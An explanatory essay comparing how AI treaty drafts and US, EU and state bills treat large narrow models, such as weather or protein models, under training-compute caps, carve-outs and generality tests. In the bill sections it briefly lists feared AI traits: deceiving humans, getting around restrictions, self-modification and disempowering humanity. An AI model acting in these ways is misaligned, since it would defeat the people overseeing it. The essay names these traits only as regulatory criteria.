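# Should limits on AI training compute apply to narrow systems too?

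## What is a compute cap, and why is it disputed for narrow systems?

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Several proposals to ban or delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, rely mainly on such a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It would prohibit all training above a fixed number of operations and have the United States and China police the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and reports that most of them set their thresholds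 by training compute, though at very different levels.

A compute cap prohibits developers from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The compute thresholds in existing law instead impose duties on developers who pass them, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

People who propose caps want to stop very capable general models. But training a weather model uses the same kind of arithmetic as training a chatbot, and a large enough weather model would reach the same limit. The dispute is over whether the law should block such a model, allow it, or decide case by case.

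### Counting the operations

A training-compute cap limits the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a system. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, or operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. FLOP is like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOPS is like its speed.

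A model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer passes examples through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. Pre-training is the initial run, usually on a very large body of data, in which the model learns general patterns. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, or reinforcement learning, in which the computer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely.

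The total follows from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, give the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the run achieves in practice. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through the simplest case, a single Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its full 312 trillion operations per second, and arrive at about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Scher and colleagues take 16 of the newer Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and assume that they run at half their peak speed. Those chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The H100 also serves as a yardstick for other hardware: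 one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip, whatever the make.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model's design. For a typical large language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The European Commission applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula holds only for that family of designs. For a protein or weather model built differently, the developer has to count the operations in one pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes, or use the chip formula instead.

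There is less agreement on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Their one exception was a narrow system, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. They also gave this advice before developers of reasoning models began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. The European Commission tells developers checking a model against the AI Act's highest threshold to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower cap on post-training, which would also cover any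 further training of models that existed before the treaty.

### Why compute, of all things

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but settle for limiting training compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers for much the same reason, because they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, easily if imperfectly.

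Developers can estimate a run's compute before training starts, which matters a great deal to advocates of a ban. They can work it out from the planned model and data, and have good financial reasons to do so, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one ten times larger about $70 million. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. An inspector can therefore refuse a run before it starts. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take far more intrusive measures.

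Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run used. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies make, and a cloud provider can record how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. Outsiders can't check a benchmark score this way, and a developer may be able to lower the score on purpose while leaving the model's real abilities almost intact. By contrast, using less compute with the same training methods generally produces a weaker model, although algorithmic progress (better training methods) lets the same FLOP produce a more capable model each year.

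Compute caps depend on a link between training compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a general-purpose model and its loss, a measure of prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and better performance with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler describe this chain but stress that each link is loose, so training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that regulators should use it as a first filter. A model above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine what the developer must do.

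A cap relies more heavily on compute as a measure than a threshold that triggers closer examination does, because no examination follows a cap. Defenders of caps accept this because they distrust the examination. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests for dangerous abilities cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Scher and colleagues add that no one knows at what scale of training the danger begins, and that it is better to set the limit too low than too high because of the harm that a high limit could allow.

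The case for a compute cap has a gap when applied to narrow systems, because the scaling laws that Heim and Koessler rely on describe general-purpose models. They say that a compute limit makes sense in a specialised field only if similar laws hold there. For specialised biological tools, they found too little research to tell, and thought that data quality mattered much more than it does for general models. An inspector can count the FLOP used to train a protein model as easily as the FLOP used to train a chatbot, but it is much less clear how well that count indicates danger.

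A law could limit something other than total FLOP. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, defines the forbidden system by its abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and gives no figure for compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes regulating how AI companies divide their compute, for example by requiring that 70% of it go to serving customers. Both approaches raise the question of narrow systems in some form, but a cap raises it most sharply because it forbids systems based only on the amount of compute used.

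### Narrow, general and in between

A narrow system is built for a single task or domain. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A general-purpose model can perform many unrelated tasks. For example, a large language model trained on text from across the internet can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form.

ESM3 is harder to classify. It works like a language model, but its training data are mostly biological sequences, and biologists can use it in many ways. Heim and Koessler distinguish it from both single-task tools such as AlphaFold 2 and general models. It is narrow if biology counts as one domain, but fairly general if each use counts as a separate task.

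Training compute alone does not determine whether a model is narrow. The European Commission's guidelines describe several imaginary models, most of which take exactly 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The one trained on a broad range of internet text is probably general-purpose, while the ones that forecast weather, play chess or transcribe speech are not, as long as that is all they can competently do. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The speech model meets both conditions, but the Commission still classes it as narrow because transcription is all it does. Image generators have a smaller range of uses than language models, but the Commission thinks that range is wide enough for them to count as general-purpose.

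So the final test is what the model can do. For a regulator who supervises finished products, that is workable. For a ban it brings back the difficulty that led its authors to compute in the first place, since the authority must decide whether a model is narrow before anyone has trained it. (This is a reconstruction, which joins the Commission's test to the reason Scher and colleagues give for choosing compute.)

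### What a false declaration would look like

If a ban exempts narrow systems from some or all of its limits, somebody has to decide who qualifies. The applicant knows the most about the model and has the most to gain from an exemption. Misdeclaration means telling the authority that a model is narrow when it is general or is meant to become so. Developers gain more from misdeclaring when the cap is tighter. A developer could describe a broad language model as a medical assistant, or accurately declare a model narrow while intending to broaden it later through post-training.

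Chip records alone would probably not show whether a model is being trained for a narrow purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a scheme in which data-centre operators prove that their chips' activity matches an approved pattern. The pattern may reveal which model is running and on how many chips, but probably not the data, because a model answering questions about sport looks very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, an inspector who sees only the chips could struggle to tell a model training on medical records from an identical one training on all kinds of data.

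Sorting compute by purpose has caused the same problem in other settings. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how much of their compute goes into making AI more capable. They admit that this category is hard to define precisely, and they count misclassifying such work among the attacks on their scheme that worry them most.

Even honest projects raise a related concern. An exemption for very large narrow models would leave very large groups of chips in legitimate use, and their owners could switch them to another purpose. Writers on arms control use the term "breakout" for when a party leaves an agreement and builds what it forbids before others can respond.

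### The possible rules

A legislature or a treaty conference has five basic options. The gains and losses below assume that some narrow systems are large enough to reach the cap.

| Rule | What it does | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cap | Sets one compute limit for every system, whatever its declared purpose | Inspectors gain, because they need not judge purpose, and developers and users of the largest narrow systems lose. |
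| Raised cap | Sets a higher limit for systems that the authority accepts as narrow | Developers of large narrow systems gain room up to the second limit, and everyone else bears the risk of a false declaration up to that size. |
| Licensed exception | Lets a named training run exceed the cap under supervision, case by case | Developers with the money and patience for an application gain, and those without them lose. |
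| No cap for narrow systems | Lifts the compute limit entirely once the authority accepts a system as narrow | Narrow developers and their users gain most, and people who rely on the ban lose if the authority's check fails. |
| Lower cap for hazardous domains | Sets a stricter limit for certain narrow systems, such as models of dangerous biology | People exposed to misuse gain, and researchers in that field lose. |

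Much of the disagreement over the first four rules is about whether there should be a backstop in case a model is wrongly classified as narrow. A uniform cap still limits the size of such a model, and a raised cap does the same at a higher level. If narrow systems have no cap, the compute rules provide no backstop. Under licensed exceptions, the supervisors of each run are the backstop, so the protection depends on how much access they have to the code and data.

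These rules can also be combined. Scher and colleagues define AI so broadly that they concede the definition may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They keep it broad because a treaty that covered only today's methods might push researchers towards new ones outside its reach. Their cap therefore applies by default to driving models as well as chatbots, with licensed exceptions for activities that the treaty's technical body judges safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The 2023 US executive order on AI paired a general threshold with one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, although developers who passed either threshold only had to report it.

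## How do treaty proposals treat large narrow systems?

Of the draft treaties that cap training compute, the one Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 has the most detailed rules for narrow systems. Under it, a company would need an international body's permission to train a very large driving or medical model, and either the United States or China could refuse. An older draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil sets the same cap, with no exemptions.

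### The limits in the MIRI agreement

The agreement caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP per model and sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Only runs above 10²² FLOP need approval before they start.

A model's purpose plays no part in any of these limits, and Article IV obliges each country to enforce them within its territory.

The 10²⁴ FLOP cap is low for general models. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two language models from 2025, took about four and five times as much compute. MIRI chose a low figure out of caution, because nobody knows where the danger begins and the best existing models might already be close to dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. MIRI also accepts that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge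 amount of value on the table".

Both reasons concern general models. MIRI does not argue that a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be dangerous, but the cap covers it because the agreement defines AI broadly.

The cap could also fall later. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability drops about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, the authority would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to hold general models at the same level of ability. The agreement restricts research into better training methods to prevent this, so a cut of that size would be needed only if the restrictions failed. But the lower cap would also apply to narrow developers, even if training methods in their own field had not improved.

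The counting rule matters for some scientific models that need more precise number formats. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as it is in the agreement's measure of chip capacity, 10²⁴ operations in a 32-bit format would count as about 2 × 10²⁴. A developer who needed 32-bit precision could then do only half as many operations under the cap as one using a 16-bit format.

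### Training without permission

Article II(2)(a) directs the parties to assume that development exceeding the limits without authorisation is aimed at creating superintelligence. A developer who secretly trained an oversized weather model could not defend the run simply by showing that no rule mentions weather models. The time to make the case for a narrow purpose is before training, when the authority can still refuse.

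The assumption has serious consequences when read with Article XII, which lets countries act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the training limits. They are to start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they may sabotage the project by computer, seize the chips or attack the facility. The evidence must normally show what the project is aiming at, and Article II(2)(a) supplies that aim for any unauthorised run over the limit. (This is an inference from the two clauses together. Scher and colleagues do not discuss the case of a narrow model.)

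A dispute would probably not go that far. Under Article XI, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and the governing council can then investigate. The draft does not specify whether proving that the model was narrow would overturn the assumption. Even if it did, the developer would still have broken the cap.

This protects strongly against a developer who trains a model first and calls it narrow when someone finds out. It does not protect against a developer who gets permission to train by deceiving the authority, because the assumption applies only to runs that the authority has not approved.

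### How a large narrow model could get permission

Article IV(4) exempts activities judged safe. It names self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and safety evaluations, and the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert agency, judges which other activities are safe. An exemption, or "carve-out," can either allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would otherwise need approval on their merits.

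Suppose a national weather service wanted to train a forecasting model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

1. Its government would report the run to the agency in advance, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute.
2. The Director-General would have to judge the activity safe, and the agency would have to authorise a carve-out that covered it.
3. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, could block the carve-out. Article III gives each member a veto over the agency's decisions.
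4. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would have to approve the run in writing before it began.

Scher and colleagues require the inspectors' approval for all runs above 10²² FLOP and do not exclude runs that have an exemption. Read literally, this would let each of the two powers refuse twice, first when the agency considers the exemption and again when the run is ready to start. During training, the agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities.

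If the weather service trained its model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it would need no exemption from the cap, but it would still have to report the run and get the inspectors' approval. With 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, it could train without a report or approval. Its chips might still be controlled, because the agreement requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility, whatever it is used for.

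Countries outside the council depend on its two members. If a European weather centre needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, its government could make the case to the council but would have no vote. The council can add members, though each new member would also have a veto. A member could use its veto to hold back a rival's self-driving industry, and Article IV doesn't require it to give a safety reason.

Carve-outs depend on whether the activity is safe, not on whether the model is narrow. The listed examples include safety evaluations, which may well involve general models. A model that only designed toxins would be extremely narrow, but the Director-General would have good reason to refuse it a carve-out. Scher and colleagues therefore avoid defining "narrow" in the exemption clause, but developers get little guidance on what would qualify. The clause contains no criteria for safety, no deadline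 for a decision and no appeal for a developer whose application fails.

The scope of a single carve-out is also unclear. The clause refers to "activities", so the agency could perhaps exempt all training of driving models at once, or it could require a separate decision for each model. A blanket exemption would be close to raising the cap for a whole industry, while case-by-case decisions would be licensed exceptions. Either way, Article II(2)(a) requires explicit authorisation, so a developer could not rely on the agreement's general encouragement of useful applications.

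The clause also leaves a gap for post-training, because it mentions runs above the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but not post-training runs above 10²³. If a driving company adapted a general vision model from before the agreement, its work would count as post-training and face a limit ten times lower than training a new model from scratch. It is unclear whether the agency could exempt this work. The agency would have some reason to be stricter here, because MIRI set the lower limit to prevent large modifications to the many powerful models that are already publicly available. The adapted model may also still have general abilities.

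Article VI also lets the council limit the total supply of chips by restricting annual production, so that no country can build up enough spare capacity for a breakout. The restriction is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". Even with generous carve-outs, developers of narrow systems might therefore lack the hardware to use them.

### Freer rules for research than for training

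Article VIII is much more permissive toward narrow systems. It restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as better methods for training general-purpose models. Research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

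Permission to do research under Article VIII does not change the compute limits, so a climate scientist could freely design a new kind of model but would still need a carve-out to train it above 10²⁴ FLOP. Climate modelling and materials science are not among the examples in Article IV(4), so they would have to qualify as other activities that the Director-General deems safe.

The two articles conflict even below the cap. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the agency's whitelist. MIRI explains that the list would cover methods from before the agreement, so a newer method in a monitored run would be a sign of forbidden research. Yet Article VIII encourages researchers to invent new methods for narrow applications. If the climate scientist invented a better design, the agency would have to add it to the whitelist before anyone could use it in a run above 10²² FLOP. The agency can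 do so, but either council member can again veto the change. The agency would also have to check that the method would not help someone train a better general model, which may be hard when narrow and general models share much of their design.

The agency's research division would decide where the boundary lies and could move it as conditions changed. Scher and colleagues also suggest placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A laboratory building narrow systems with methods close to those of general AI could therefore have foreign auditors on site even though its work was legal.

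When a reader described Article VIII in a public comment as a committee that decides which research to ban, one of the drafters replied that the team did not yet have good answers about the details. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given a few months before the agreement came out, Scher (2025) listed the difficulty of telling benign AI from dangerous AI among the main challenges of verification.

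### What changed from version to version

MIRI had published an earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a ban. *Article IV* of that draft has the same numbers and examples of exempt activities as the November version, but it requires a two-thirds majority of the council to approve a carve-out. In the November version, a carve-out takes effect unless somebody objects. This makes routine exemptions easier, but it also lets a single objection stop a carve-out that two thirds of the council supports.

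The November version restricts less research than the earlier draft. In the earlier draft, Article VIII restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models (the most advanced general models) if it would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version restricts such work only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification. This helps developers of narrow systems, who often borrow and improve methods from general AI.

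Later publications kept the compute limits unchanged. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats all three and describes the exemption as covering specialised runs "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". It no longer gives self-driving vehicles as an example. MIRI calls the summary informal and very abbreviated, so the omission probably saves space and doesn't reflect a change of policy. Scher and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, and in the main text they still promised explicit carve-outs for safe applications, with self-driving cars as the example. The clauses remain in the appendices of the longer 2025 version.

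### A cap without exemptions

Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty (2023) would have countries prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Systems between that threshold and a lower Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would be legal, but their developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. The treaty defines AI broadly enough to include any machine-learning method that approximates a cognitive task, and it has no clause that lets narrow systems exceed the Moratorium Threshold.

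The treaty distinguishes narrow from general systems but does not use the distinction to limit which systems its compute cap covers. It defines artificial general intelligence partly as AI that is not confined to a specific domain, and bans it separately, regardless of compute. Article XI also lists an AI's domain of application among the criteria that countries may use in their own regulations. Those regulations may not interfere with the treaty's obligations, so a country could set a stricter limit for biological models, for example, but not a higher one for medical models.

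This ban is also broader than MIRI's in that Miotti and Wasil would prohibit countries from allowing anyone to develop, possess, or use a system above the threshold. A hospital that relied on a diagnostic model above the threshold would have to give it up when the treaty came into force. Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using models from before the agreement and train them further within the post-training limit.

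The two caps use the same figure but count operations differently. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues at MIRI convert to 16-bit ones. If one 32-bit operation is worth two 16-bit operations, Miotti and Wasil's cap is about twice as high as MIRI's. A model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations would exceed MIRI's cap but might stay under Miotti and Wasil's.

Developers could train larger narrow systems only if the cap itself were raised. The parties would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, and a future international agency could adjust it. But the treaty provides a single threshold, so raising it to help a protein or weather model would raise it for language models too. The drafters expect pressure to lower it, noting that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve.

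A critic defended this strictness in a public reply to the treaty, though in response to a different kind of exemption. A related policy paper had proposed letting a single multinational consortium build AI above the cap. The critic objected that a cap is either low enough to be safe, in which case countries will want exemptions for their own critical projects, or high enough to be dangerous, in which case the consortium should not exceed it either. The critic also argued that people can understand and accept a rule of "zero exceptions", but not one that trusts some builders more than others.

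The critic did not discuss narrow systems, and this argument is somewhat weaker when applied to them. The consortium's system would have been as dangerous as anyone else's, whereas a weather model is a different kind of system. The political worry still applies, because every country will have some project that it considers important enough for an exemption, and one successful application would encourage others.

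A commenter on the MIRI agreement took a more relaxed view of exceptions. If safety researchers needed more compute, they could petition the international body, which would ask independent experts to confirm the need and then provide it. The commenter thought the agreement was right to handle such requests as exceptions instead of designing the whole plan around them. The same procedure could serve a narrow developer, at least where the developer has a government willing to take up the case. It would suit a national weather service better than a small company with a new idea for detecting cancer. (The extension to narrow systems is again a reconstruction.)

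### Oversight in place of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues review treaty proposals and then make their own, which would use a compute threshold differently. As they describe it in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, crossing the threshold would not in itself be illegal, but developers who did so would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models and information security.

These proposals address risks from advanced general-purpose AI. If the threshold counted only compute, a large narrow model would undergo the same audits as a general one. This would burden its developer less than a ban, because the project could proceed after passing the audits, and auditors could check whether the model really was narrow. Mistaking a narrow model for a general one would therefore delay the project and add expense, whereas under a ban it could end the project. For people who want a ban, the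 weakness is that a general model could also proceed after passing audits they do not trust.

| Draft | Compute limit | Does a narrow purpose change it? | Who decides | What the drafters leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, MIRI's earlier draft (2025) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² | Only through a carve-out for a safe activity | Two thirds of the council, with the Director-General judging safety | What counts as safe |
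| Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | Ban above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for post-training, and approval needed above 10²² | Only through a carve-out for a safe activity | The technical agency, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Criteria, deadlines, and whether a carve-out can cover post-training |
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Ban above 10²⁴, safeguards required above 10²¹ | No | The parties, who can change the cap only for everyone | How to treat a beneficial model that needs more compute |
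| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | Audits above a compute threshold | Their concern is general-purpose AI, but compute is the trigger | Auditors under the treaty | Whether a large narrow model needs the full audit |

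## How do laws and bills treat large narrow models?

Laws in California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents, and most of the bills before the US Congress would impose similar duties. These laws and bills differ in how they define the models they cover. Some use compute alone, some add a test of generality, some base coverage on what a model can do, and one bill bases it on the building that houses the computers.

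None of these laws and bills would clearly forbid training a weather model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI agreement. The reasons vary by law or bill, and some would no longer hold if the model were larger.

### Compute alone

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, regardless of its purpose. The bill opens with a concern about AI that approaches human level "in virtually all domains", but no later clause exempts a model confined to one domain. Its definition of AI covers software that makes predictions from what it perceives of its surroundings, which describes a weather model well.

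At 10²⁵ FLOP, the weather model is exempt only because it is ten times below the threshold. If its developer trained a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. The developer could not release the model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for deception, loss of control, use as a weapon and danger to critical infrastructure. Few of these risks apply to a forecasting model, except perhaps the last, since power grids depend on forecasts.

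The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition that excluded weather models, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. The bill counts every operation once, whatever its precision, which is more favorable to scientific developers than MIRI's rule.

The bill would give the Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would not ban any training, but if Congress used the same definition in a licensing law, large narrow models would need licences too.

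### Compute and generality

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The weather model's training compute is right at that threshold, but the presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's reason for excluding pure forecasting models does not depend on size, so the weather model would still be excluded if it had used ten or a hundred times as much compute.

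Adding a feature could change more. Suppose the developer trained the model to write forecasts as prose bulletins. It would then generate language, and with its compute it would meet the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. The developer could reply that bulletins are all it can competently write, as the Commission accepts for speech transcription. That defence would weaken if users found that the model could also answer questions about medicine. (The Commission does not discuss this case.)

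California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

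The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, uses the same three conditions and compute threshold. Compute used for the original run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all counts toward the threshold. Duties increase with the developer's size. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need assessments by a licensed outside body. But every tier applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. A company that built only weather models would have no duties, however much compute it used, and a company that also built chatbots would have duties only for the chatbots.

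A weather model would probably fall outside the bill, because failing one condition is enough and it would be hard to argue that anyone designed the model for general output. Its training data might count as broad, since they can cover the whole planet over decades. Its developer might also adapt it to predict air pollution and ocean waves, though the developer and the regulator might disagree about whether those are distinct tasks.

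A dishonest developer also needs to fail only one. It could train a language model on a large but specialised collection, such as computer code, and argue that the data were not broad. Code is an awkward case because a strong programming model could help to automate AI research, which is one of the dangers that worry MIRI most. A regulator would have good arguments against the claim, since programs do almost everything that computers do, but the developer could still delay its duties by disputing the point. (This is a reconstruction.)

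The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold by rule, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor. The bill provides no matching power to lower it, so the Under Secretary could exempt harmless large models but could not respond in the same way if algorithmic progress made smaller models dangerous.

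Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, added a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could then train frontier models without any obligations under the act. The lowest tier in the FRONTIER Act has no revenue floor. For narrow systems, a revenue test would be a poor substitute for a test of purpose, because it would exempt a small company's general model and burden a large company's weather model.

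### Dangerous abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), from Sanders and Casar, comes closest to the treaties in severity because it would prohibit systems outright. It would ban AI with broad human-level abilities, AI that could "easily be modified" to have them, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The last category does not require broad abilities, though it is hard to imagine a narrow system fitting it.

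A separate clause bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in Reason magazine in November 2026, reports that it lists six such traits and that any one makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

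None of these traits requires the system to be general. A program that only designed toxins could qualify, and so perhaps could one that only designed better AI chips, if a court thought that it greatly accelerated AI research. A narrow purpose is therefore no defence against this clause. (The examples are inferences from the listed traits.)

The weather model has none of these traits, so neither ban would cover it. But the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal department had written its rules. The sponsors' summary gives no compute figure or list of exempt fields for the pause, so whether it would cover the weather model depends on the meaning of "advanced". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That suggests that narrow scientific models were not the target, but his remarks would not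 bind the department.

Under the bill, a developer who misjudges a model's abilities could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty." Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Before training a model, a scientist would have to think hard about what it might be able to do, which Scher and colleagues say nobody can predict with confidence.

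### The size of the building

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would limit construction instead of training. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed laws on product approval, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. Existing data centres could keep training anything, including chatbots.

The bill defines an AI data centre in two ways. One covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. The other covers sites with more than 20 megawatts of power that have either liquid cooling or server racks able to draw 20 kilowatts each. This second definition does not mention AI, and the bill has no exception for science, so the bill could stop a weather service from building a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that ran only conventional physics simulations.

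At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 100 days on about 1,200 H100 chips. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the cluster would draw less than 2 megawatts. A new building for it would be far below the power limit, but its use might still count as developing AI at scale. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 23,000 chips and 35 megawatts, which is above the limit.

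The export clause could matter more to foreign weather services. It would ban the sale of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few countries are likely to adopt all of these laws soon, since they cover union jobs and local votes on construction. A foreign forecaster could lose access to American chips even if nobody had judged its model dangerous.

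The weather model and a version twenty times larger would fare as follows:

| Law or bill | Test | Weather model at 10²⁵ FLOP | Weather model at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Free | Government testing, with no release until the developer complies |
| EU AI Act | Generality, then compute | Free of the duties for general-purpose models | The same |
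| SB 53 (California law) | Generality and more than 10²⁶ operations | Free | Free |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Generality and more than 10²⁶ operations | Free | Free |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Abilities | Outside both bans, and paused only if "advanced" | The same |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (bill) | Use or power of the site | Legal in an existing data centre, doubtful in a new one | Legal in an existing data centre, illegal in a new one of 35 megawatts |

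### The newest bills in Congress

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, appeared around the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models.

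Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but not before training it. A developer could therefore dispute a model's classification after training, when the authority would have a finished model to test.

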